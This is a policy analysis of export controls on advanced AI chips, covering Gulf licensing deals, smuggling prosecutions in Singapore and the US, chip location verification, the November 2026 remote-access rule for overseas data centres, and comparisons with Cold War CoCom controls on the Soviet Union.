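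After the withdrawal, some exporters also asked whether an older control still applied. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion rule had moved this requirement into its new worldwide licence requirement, which BIS was no longer enforcing.

BIS answered a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which says that the older requirement still applies but that genuine data-centre operators need not stop using the chips they already have. Warren's letter quotes a press report that China may have gained access to thousands of advanced chips through an oversight. If those chips are in overseas data centres, the guidance may let their owners keep running them.

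### What the Gulf states agreed to

The Trump administration replaced the general caps with separate agreements. In May 2025 it announced a partnership with the UAE, which promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it would build at home. That November the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

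On 10 July 2026 BIS went further and removed the licence requirement for certain buyers in the UAE. The public conditions are as follows.

| | UAE, under the July 2026 rule | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries | Humain, under licence |
| Ownership | G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again | No public condition |
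| End users | Every end user must be on the approved list | Set by the licence |
| Security and reporting | No data-centre standards in the rule | Required, but details not public |
| Quantity | No cap in the rule | Up to 35,000 GB300s in the November 2025 authorisation |

The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Approval for Emirati government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations or contractors. Other companies can apply, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the State Department and the President's national security adviser. BIS considers each applicant's ability to comply and its record.

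BIS says the Gulf agreements have "strong security conditions", but outsiders cannot assess those conditions because they are not public. Warren objects that G42 received licence-free access despite concerns about diversion to China, and after Emirati investors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures.

The change makes it harder for BIS to review sales in advance, since an approved buyer no longer applies for a licence. BIS can still visit the buyer and has an export control officer in the UAE. The expiry date gives Washington leverage over G42 until April 2027, much like the annual licences for South Korean and Taiwanese factories in China. If G42 becomes an American company, American law will apply to it directly, but Washington will lose the leverage the expiry date provides.

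### Singapore uses its fraud law

Singapore applies the controls that multilateral regimes agree on, but its government says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls. Singapore has instead prosecuted chip traders for fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about where the servers would end up.

Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025. Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) reports that they charged four companies on 1 July 2026 and that the authorities seized assets worth S$56 million. Servers from the American firms Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, had gone to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. In November, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a company director, the fifth person accused, according to Tan's *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026). Those charges involve 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's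 *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight chips, a common design, the total would be more than 7,300 chips.

Fraud law lets Singapore act without adopting the American control list, so it can present the case as protecting honest business and avoid taking sides against China. But reselling a server is not fraud unless the trader makes a false statement, so the charge depends on the supplier having asked who the end user was. The supplier's end-user form serves the same purpose as the promise in CoCom's import certificate, except that a company collects it instead of a government.

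### Permits in Malaysia and Taiwan, and cases in American courts

In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit to export, transship or transit advanced American AI chips. Traders must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving them. This closed an important gap, because Malaysian officials could now hold a shipment that lacked a permit without proving that it was going to China. Traders can still evade the rule by describing servers containing the chips as something else. Taiwan's main step was to list Huawei and SMIC, so Taiwanese firms need permission to send them controlled goods.

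The United States has also asked for such measures in trade talks. BIS says that recent trade agreements require several countries to align their controls with American ones and coordinate enforcement. In return, these countries get better access to the American market, which most partners value far more than quicker export licences.

American prosecutors have brought the largest cases.

| Case | Conduct | Stage reached |
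|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, using false paperwork | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Three people linked to Super Micro | Allegedly conspired to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia | Indicted in March 2026 |
| Singapore server cases | Allegedly lied to server suppliers | Five people and at least four companies charged by November 2026 |

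One defendant in the Super Micro case co-founded the company and sat on its board. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

Chip traders who evade export controls typically name the product correctly but lie about its destination, unlike Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, which lied about the product. CoCom used delivery verifications to catch false destinations, but a trader can get around such a check by setting up servers in Malaysia, showing them to an inspector and sending them on a month later.

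### How many chips have reached China?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The estimate relies on public evidence, such as press reports about smugglers and their prices, and the range is wide because little of the trade is visible.

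The Super Micro indictment provides a rough check on estimates of chip smuggling. The $2.5 billion in the indictment would buy about 67,000 chips if an eight-chip server costs $300,000, or 50,000 if it costs $400,000. If the allegation is true, an estimate of 10,000 smuggled chips a year looks too low, unless smuggling was far lower in 2024 than in the period the indictment covers.

The total also depends on how much of the trade prosecutors have found. It would be about 134,000 chips if this case were half of all smuggling over the same period, and about 268,000 if it were a quarter. ARI (2026), an advocacy group seeking more money for BIS, cites the Justice Department's cases as proof that smugglers have moved billions of dollars' worth of chips. The cases support that claim if the charges hold up, but they are a poor guide to the annual rate of smuggling because prosecutors may take years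 to find a scheme.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Officials could use location verification to check whether a chip has moved after an inspection. A landmark, which is a computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the signed number back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

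The landmark measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than:

distance = 200 × (total time − processing time) ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor and the landmark is in nearby Singapore. The reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, and the chip is known to take 1 millisecond to produce the signature. The signal therefore spent 2 milliseconds travelling there and back, which puts the chip within 200 kilometres of the landmark. Even if the signal went by radio, which travels at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the chip would be within 300 kilometres and could not be in China.

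If a smuggler moves the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, a signal from Singapore takes at least 26 milliseconds to travel there and back through fibre, and software cannot shorten that time. But a slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved. If the reply takes 41 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, a range that includes Shenzhen, or still in Johor on a congested network.

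The method has other limits. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a fast reply to a landmark there might not rule out China. More landmarks would narrow the area. A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot reply, so officials need a rule for how long a chip can go without replying. A thief who extracted the secret key could send the chip's replies from a computer near the landmark. The delay also indicates only where the chip is, so it would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting the chip from abroad.

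### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require a way to check where exported chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment and as far as practicable, a security mechanism on covered chips that are exported.

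Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements or location signals as options for the mechanism, so signal delay is not required. A company's statement would add little protection against the fraud in the court cases, which consisted of false statements. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, so an owner who knows the date could borrow or move servers beforehand. Surprise visits would be harder to prepare for, but the host government would have to allow them.

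The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. Both statements could be true, since timing a signal is simple but protecting the key in millions of chips from theft is harder.

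On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill, including the Chip Security Act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Days later, the House text included the act along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

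### Why should partners block chips that Washington sells?

The United States asks partners to stop chips from reaching China but has approved some sales there itself. In 2025 BIS first restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and then agreed to license it. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 and that the government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse such licences and began judging applications case by case, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. Exporters must meet conditions on security, testing and production. For example, they cannot sell China more than half the volume they sell to American customers.

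A partner could reasonably conclude that Washington objects more to someone else profiting from the chips than to China having them. CoCom members had the same suspicion about American computer exports in the 1970s. As in the first section's assurance game, a state will sell if it expects the other supplier to sell, even if it fears the buyer.

The approved sales could also help enforcement. If Chinese companies can buy H200s legally, they have less reason to pay smugglers for them, and officials in Malaysia can concentrate on the newer chips that remain banned. This works only if the US government approves enough sales to meet demand and customs officers can tell the permitted models from the banned ones inside a sealed server.

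Singapore brought new charges in July and November 2026, months after the January change, so its authorities have not lost interest. But the charges are weak evidence about enforcement since the change, because they rest on Singapore's own fraud law and come from an investigation that began earlier. Better evidence would be the number of permits Malaysia refuses and whether Singapore opens cases about shipments made since January.

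As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block individual sales of advanced chips to China. American diplomats would then find it easier to ask Malaysia to stop the same chips from reaching China.

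## Can export controls reach computing power rented through the cloud?

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one abroad. Until November 2026, American export controls mostly did not cover such rentals, because the chip stayed where it was. Since 19 November, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. The new rule still controls the chips rather than the rental, and it works only if the data centre's operator knows who its customers really are.

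### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

Suppose a Chinese AI company rents 2,000 H100s from a Singaporean cloud company, which owns the chips and keeps them in Johor, Malaysia. Engineers in Beijing log in, upload their data and start training a model. Some weeks later they download the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Only data crosses a border, because the chips stay in Johor throughout.

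In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS also held that a company could let foreigners use software on an American server if they could not download the code or receive controlled know-how. This advice came years before anyone rented thousands of chips to train a language model.

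As a result, an exporter would have needed a licence to sell the 2,000 chips to the Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor, but the company could rent them from a Singaporean owner without one.

The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have narrowed the gap by controlling the weights of some advanced models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised cloud companies to ask whether a customer meant to export the model it was training, since a provider could be liable for aiding an unlicensed export. BIS never enforced the rule and deleted the control on weights in November 2026, so the engineers in Beijing can still download their model.

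### Which governments have a claim?

Four governments have some connection to the rental in Johor.

| Government | Connection | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The chips are American | Whether the operator can buy more chips, and on what terms |
| Malaysia | The data centre is on its territory | Building permits, electricity, inspections and access to records |
| Singapore | The cloud company is based there | The company's duty to check its customers and report on them |
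| China | The customer is based there | Whether its companies may send data abroad or comply with foreign rules |

Malaysia could send an inspector to the data center immediately, but the United States has the most reason to act. The United States only has a claim over chips it has already allowed to be exported, so its main practical power over the operator is to block the next delivery.

Washington could order an American cloud company to identify its customers without claiming authority over any foreign firm. The first American attempt to deal with remote access began with this approach.

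### From identity checks to a licence

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, contact details, source of payment and login IP addresses, and report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department relied on emergency powers against malicious cyber activity, so it did not have to argue that a rental was an export.

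The proposed rule would not have stopped the training in Johor. It covered the Singaporean company only if the company resold an American service, and even then it would have required only a report on the training. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement to report AI training.

In May 2025 BIS warned in guidance that a company might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train models for customers headquartered in China, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider could seldom know that a model would be used this way. The guidance would not cover a company training an ordinary chatbot, even if an army later used the same model.

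BIS went further for the chips it licenses for sale to China itself. Its January 2026 rule requires the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must also list any remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other named places. These are licence conditions, so they cannot apply to a data centre that needed no licence.

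Members of Congress wanted to give the department clearer power to control remote access itself. The Remote Access Security Act would do this by amending the export control law of 2018. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, listed it among upcoming laws.

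The administration acted without waiting for Congress. BIS issued its rule in mid-November, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone outside the bureau. BIS must still enforce the rule, despite the staff shortages and unfinished checks that its auditors described.

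### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies the licence requirement to the hardware. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask.

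Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. An operator can provide 759 H100s and stay just below the limit. If each server holds eight chips, the 95th server crosses it. At the server prices used earlier, 95 servers cost about $28 million to $38 million.

Chips at several sites count together if the data centres are "linked", meaning they share resources, balance work and replicate data as a single whole. There is no de minimis exception, so using a server built by a foreign company does not exempt an operator from the rule.

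The rule applies to existing chips by treating a change in how an operator uses them as a transfer. Suppose an operator in Norway bought 1,000 H100s in 2025 for Norwegian customers and now wants to rent them all to a Chinese lab. The operator needs an American licence even though the chips will stay in the same racks, and even if it bought them second-hand and never dealt with an American company. This is probably the part of the rule most open to legal challenge. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen its legal basis by explicitly authorising the department to control remote access.

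BIS applied a second requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Advanced chips going there now need a licence unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Exporters must report these exempt sales.

The following examples show how the two requirements fit together.

| Situation since 19 November 2026 | American licence? |
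|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports 100 H100s for local customers | Yes, because Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| An American cloud company imports 5,000 H100s to Malaysia for European customers | No, but the exporter must report the sale |
| The same American company wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese lab | Yes |
| A Norwegian operator rents 500 H100s to a Chinese lab | No, because 7.9 million TPP is below the threshold |
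| A Norwegian operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations | No, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |

BIS reviews licence applications for remote access case by case. It exempted recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, because it considers them less of a threat. Chipmakers, exporters and data-centre operators must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including anyone who indirectly owns or controls those customers.

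Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Washington can do little else to a foreign company that bought its chips legally and signed its contracts when renting was allowed. Morrison Foerster considers several of BIS's claims about such earlier arrangements contestable. European governments made a similar complaint in 1982, when the pipeline sanctions overrode existing contracts.

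Under the rule, BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the United States may restrict imports from them, require more licences for their chips or lower their standing in its export control system.

### What can an operator see?

A bank can examine the transactions of a customer it suspects, but a cloud company usually has much less information to examine, especially if it rents out whole servers and the customer installs its own software.

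| What the operator can record | What it cannot safely infer |
|---|---|
| **Identity:** company registration, directors, declared owners | Whether the company is acting for someone else |
| **Payment:** the bank, the payer's name and country | Who supplied the payer with the money |
| **Chip-hours:** how many chips the customer used, and for how long | What the chips calculated |
| **Network traffic:** login addresses, and the amount of data moving between chips and out of the building | Where the user really is, or whether the data is a model |

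The rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which login addresses don't reliably show. Engineers at a German carmaker may log in from Shanghai, and engineers at a Chinese lab may log in from Singapore or route their traffic through a server there. Ownership records are better evidence, but a Chinese lab could ask an unrelated Singaporean company to rent the chips and pass on the access. This would be illegal, because the rule covers "indirect" access, but the company would look to the operator like an ordinary paying customer from Singapore.

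Chip-hours are the most reliable record because the operator needs them for billing. They set an upper limit on how much computation a customer could have done, and a customer that uses thousands of chips continuously for two months is probably training a model. Heavy traffic between the chips also suggests training, but answering users' questions with a very large model can produce heavy traffic too, because companies split such models across many chips.

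The exemption for recommender systems makes the operator's job harder. Above the threshold, a Chinese retailer may train a recommender on the same chips that a Chinese lab may not use to train a language model. To be sure which one a customer is training, the operator would have to inspect the customer's programs, as inspectors did for some exported supercomputers under the 1991 conditions. It could instead accept a written statement from the customer, but dishonest customers would also provide one.

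### From chip-days to total operations

The total number of operations in a training run is roughly:

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a lab rents 2,400 H100s for 90 days. Each can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but real training programs spend much of their time waiting for data, so we assume they achieve 40 percent of that rate. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is 2,400 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 7.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

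The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on chips with the same peak speed as the H100. The lab in the example would use 2,400 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 5.2 million chip-hours, nearly twice as many. The leading models of 2026 need far more than V3 did.

The 2,400 chips have a combined TPP of 37.9 million, more than three times the threshold. If the lab instead splits the same rental among four operators, with 600 chips from each, each operator provides only 9.5 million TPP and none needs a licence.

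A threshold on total operations would fail in the same way. The executive order behind the 2024 reporting proposal used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A customer who got 3 × 10²⁵ operations from each of four providers would have 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total, but no provider would see a run large enough to report.

Splitting the work between sites makes training harder, because chips that train one model together must exchange updates constantly, and connections between distant data centres are much slower than the cables inside one. Engineers can have the chips exchange updates less often, but this may slow the training or make the model worse. The four sites may also count as linked if the lab connects them so that they work as one. But the lab could do this with its own software over the ordinary internet, and an operator that does not know about the other three sites has no reason to suspect it.

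Much of a lab's work doesn't need such a connection. A lab can use many separate sites to test ideas on small models, generate training data for a larger one, or answer users' questions. It could do the main training run on chips in China and rent small groups of chips abroad for everything else.

A customer can also stay below the threshold and take longer, because the rule limits capacity at any one time, not total use. In about five months, a lab renting 759 H100s from a single operator could use as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported for V3.

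To catch a company that splits its rentals among several cloud operators, regulators would have to add up rentals across operators by the customer's ultimate parent company. Each operator could report its large Chinese customers to a common register, similar to the common watch list that CoCom members never accepted. The register would also have to identify each customer's parent correctly, because four front companies for the same buyer would otherwise look like four separate customers.

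BIS's explanation does not make entirely clear whether the threshold applies to each of an operator's customers or to all of them together. It refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in others. If the threshold applies to each customer, ten Chinese tenants could rent 700 H100s each in the same building, but if it applies to all of them together, the second tenant would take the operator over the limit. Cloud companies have until 19 January 2027 to submit public comments asking BIS to settle such questions.

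### The objections of host countries and cloud companies

A Malaysian official could object that an American agency is deciding which customers a Malaysian company may serve in Malaysia. Singapore already says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls. The US government can reply that nobody has to buy American chips, and that anyone who does accepts American conditions. It made the same argument to General Electric's European licensees in 1982, and their governments rejected it.

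The operators are less able to resist than those licensees were. Like TSMC in the Huawei case, an operator depends on American supplies that it cannot easily replace, so an order from its own government to keep serving Chinese labs would help it little.

Host governments have a stronger argument that the policy is inconsistent. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The November rule covers overseas data centres, so Washington is restricting in Johor what it allows at home, as it did with supercomputers in 1985. American authorities can inspect domestic sites and demand their records, which partly answers the objection. But a Chinese lab gains the same computing power whether it trains its model in Texas or Malaysia.

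Customers keep trade secrets and personal data on rented machines, so privacy is a concern. They may not want an operator to collect details about their owners that could reach a foreign government, and local data protection law may limit what the operator can share. One reply is that identity checks do not require anyone to read the data, and that the threshold spares small customers. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 760 H100s for a year costs about $13 million, and a company spending that much can reasonably expect questions about who owns it. This reply is less convincing where an operator has to confirm that a program is a recommender system.

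The checks also cost money. Before the rule appeared, Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, expected heavier compliance requirements for cloud companies and data centres in Southeast Asia. American-owned competitors in the five listed countries have one less burden because they can import chips without a licence. Local companies may well suspect a commercial motive, as CoCom members did when Washington delayed their computer sales.

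The objection about lost business has the most evidence behind it. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in the rule's first weeks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks suspended loans for related projects.

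Sellers have also gone further than the rule requires. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that some sellers now refuse to supply companies that rent out AI chips if any of the capacity will go to Chinese customers. Nvidia itself had earlier limited the Chinese share to half of a company's chips. The sellers' caution makes sense because a seller is liable for what it knows about the operator's customers, and ruling out Chinese customers is easier than checking whether they stay below 12 million TPP. In practice, a fairly generous threshold may therefore have nearly the same effect as a ban.

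Other customers may replace much of the lost business. Stan reports that Asian data centres are now looking for American customers and that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell by about 7 percent in a month. The price would probably have fallen much further if nearly all the customers had been Chinese companies. But owners who borrowed money based on a Chinese contract could be in trouble even if they find a new customer at a slightly lower price.

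### How much do Chinese labs depend on rented chips?

Resales since the rule took effect suggest that Chinese companies had planned to rent chips on a large scale. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. The resales do not show which companies these were, or whether they wanted the chips to train models or run them.

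Labs with enough chips at home would have less need for overseas ones. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. They rely partly on private sources, but they also cite customs data. China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China, because China counts servers by where they were made, even if they came through Malaysia. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips, though not necessarily restricted models. If the estimate is even roughly right, China's AI companies as a group would still have many chips to use without renting any overseas.

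SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training to China and run finished models overseas. The rule covers both uses, but running models is much easier to split across many small rentals because each copy works independently. A large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips.

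## How much have allied export controls held back their targets?

Export controls have often made their targets wait longer and pay more, but they have rarely kept a technology away for good. Estimates of the effect differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

- items denied, meaning goods a buyer wanted and never got;
- cost and delay, meaning how much more it paid and how much longer it waited for the goods it did get;
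- the gap in capability, meaning how many years its own industry is behind;
- military effect, meaning what its armed forces cannot do as a result.

A smuggling case is evidence of a leak, but it cannot show that the controls had no effect. Suppose a country wants 100,000 chips and smugglers bring it 20,000, a year late and at twice the price. Even if prosecutors proved every shipment, the controls would still have denied the country 80,000 chips. Measuring the effect requires knowing what the country would have bought without the controls, which courts don't need to establish.

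### What Soviet agencies asked for and got

There is unusually good evidence of unmet Soviet demand for Western technology. In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave the West documents on how Moscow collected foreign technology. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985) made many of their figures public.

Soviet weapons designers sent requests for particular machines, samples and documents to the Military-Industrial Commission, which passed them to the KGB, military intelligence and other agencies. In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year. The agencies met about a third of them each year, and the rest stayed on the list. Over the five years from 1976 to 1980, the agencies fully met about half of all requests, according to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*.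 They probably met some requests after failing to in earlier years, so the controls only delayed those acquisitions.

Export controls only partly explain the unmet requests. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) explains that a state committee first tried to get technology by open or legal means, and turned to the intelligence services if that failed. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said in 1982 that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had came through those services, which used open as well as secret means. Export licensing cannot prevent espionage, which the National Academies thought had done more damage than smuggling or legal trade.

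Controls mattered more for machines. Over about ten years, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, some of which needed no special permission. It often used middlemen, who charged a fee or a percentage of the price. One of them, the West German Richard Mueller, ran more than 75 firms. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven VAX computers, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

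### How many years behind was the Soviet Union?

In 1981 the British economist Philip Hanson judged that CoCom's embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, because it helped delay Soviet progress. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites both men.

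The Office of the Secretary of Defense claimed in 1985 that the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years, mostly because of equipment the Soviets had acquired. This is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate, and the two probably measured different things. If both measured the same lead correctly, it must have fallen by at least half in the few years before 1978 and then hardly changed, or even grown, while the Soviets were importing hundreds of machines.

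Other estimates of the Soviet lag also differ. An intelligence estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* put the technology available for future Soviet weapons about five years behind the West's, and as much as 15 years behind in some areas of computing. The CIA's secret 1985 assessment, *Soviet Computer Technology*, found American leads of three to more than ten years and forecast that they would grow slightly. In 1987 the National Academies put the Soviet Union five to ten years behind in most dual-use technology and saw no sign that it was catching up.

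| Estimate | Evidence | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | His judgement as the official in charge | He was assessing his own programme |
| CIA, 1985 | Delivery dates of comparable American and Soviet civilian computers | Secret, so not meant to win public support |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | The Farewell documents and other intelligence | It wanted tighter controls |
| National Academies, 1987 | Classified briefings, industry testimony and visits abroad | Many panel members held senior posts in high-technology industries, which wanted looser controls |

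People who wanted more money for research could also cite a shrinking lead. An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine put the American lead in computers and microelectronics at three to five years, down from ten to twelve, in a complaint that research funding had not grown since 1965.

The CIA's method is the easiest to check, but it made the Soviets look more advanced than they were. The agency compared the dates on which each side first delivered a similar product, regardless of how many it made. In 1983 companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. It thought that counting volume and quality would add at least several years to the American lead.

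The Defense Department and the CIA disagreed less about the future. Soviet engineers had copied Intel's 8080A processor closely enough to reuse part of its product number. But the Defense Department expected copying to become much harder as chips grew more complex, which would widen the gap again.

Only Mountain tries to link his estimate of the lead to the controls, and even he does not say how large the lead would have been without them.

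### Did the Soviet economy hold itself back?

*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb the technology it obtained. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, so trying a new process was risky and brought little reward. The best test of this argument is how the Soviet Union used technology it obtained legally and with the supplier's help.

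The Soviet Union bought a complete computer memory factory from a Japanese company, which handed it over in Yerevan in December 1976. The factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but it reportedly made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, under 5 percent of its capacity. The cause was poor Soviet metal, not the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company stopped making this kind of memory in 1976, so even a successful factory would have made an old product.

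Hanson found a similar pattern in the chemical industry, where Western firms sold the Soviets a good deal of equipment and Soviet managers remained dependent on their suppliers. Some managers made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning the valve three times counterclockwise.

Soviet buyers also wasted effort competing with one another. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all pursue the same IBM computer and often outbid each other.

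But the Soviet Union could absorb technology when its leaders cared enough. By its own estimate, documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved its designers about five years. It also used copies of Texas Instruments chips in missiles and other weapons. Hanson's *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* credits foreign technology with part of Soviet economic growth. The Defense Department claimed that Western equipment had cut the lead in microelectronics by half, which would have been possible only if Soviet factories could use that equipment.

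The two explanations also depend on each other. An embargo on 100 machines deprives a country of 80 working ones if it would have put 80 to good use, but only 20 if it could have used only 20. Poor absorption therefore reduced the effect of much of CoCom's embargo, since many of the blocked machines would have been of little use. Poor absorption probably mattered more than denial in the civilian economy, while denial mattered more in military electronics, where the Soviets had their best engineers and materials.

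### Did the controls weaken Soviet forces?

The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects, because these did not need many. Civilian users and Soviet allies faced the shortages. Controls that limit quantity may therefore harm a country's economy more than its weapons programs, at least for a while.

Soviet equipment in the field was often as modern as the West's, according to the National Academies. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says* reported that a 1988 Pentagon study found the Soviets equal or ahead in tank and artillery quality. The United States was well ahead in microelectronics and stealth, and planned to use both in weapons such as accurate cruise missiles. Any military effect CoCom had was probably in weapons like these.

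Dollar estimates are no more certain. Estimates of the damage from Toshiba's milling machines differed by a factor of 100, and the National Academies were not convinced by a 1985 Defense Department study of the cost of lost technology.

Marks makes the strongest claim in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, writing that it is hardly an exaggeration to call export controls, along with NATO, the key to Western victory. His evidence is that Russia after 1989 looked like America in the early 1950s. But that is evidence about living standards, and CoCom did not stop Soviet factories from making better shoes and refrigerators. Marks also notes that the Soviet Union chose to trade little with the West, which would have held it back even without an embargo.

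### How far behind is China?

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres (nm), and a lower number means a newer process. In 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was making 7 nm chips for a Huawei phone, five years after TSMC began making 7 nm chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that SMIC had made 5 nm chips by mid-2025, again about five years after TSMC. Like the CIA's dates, these don't reflect cost or volume. SMIC is further behind in both than the five-year gap suggests, because it gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does.

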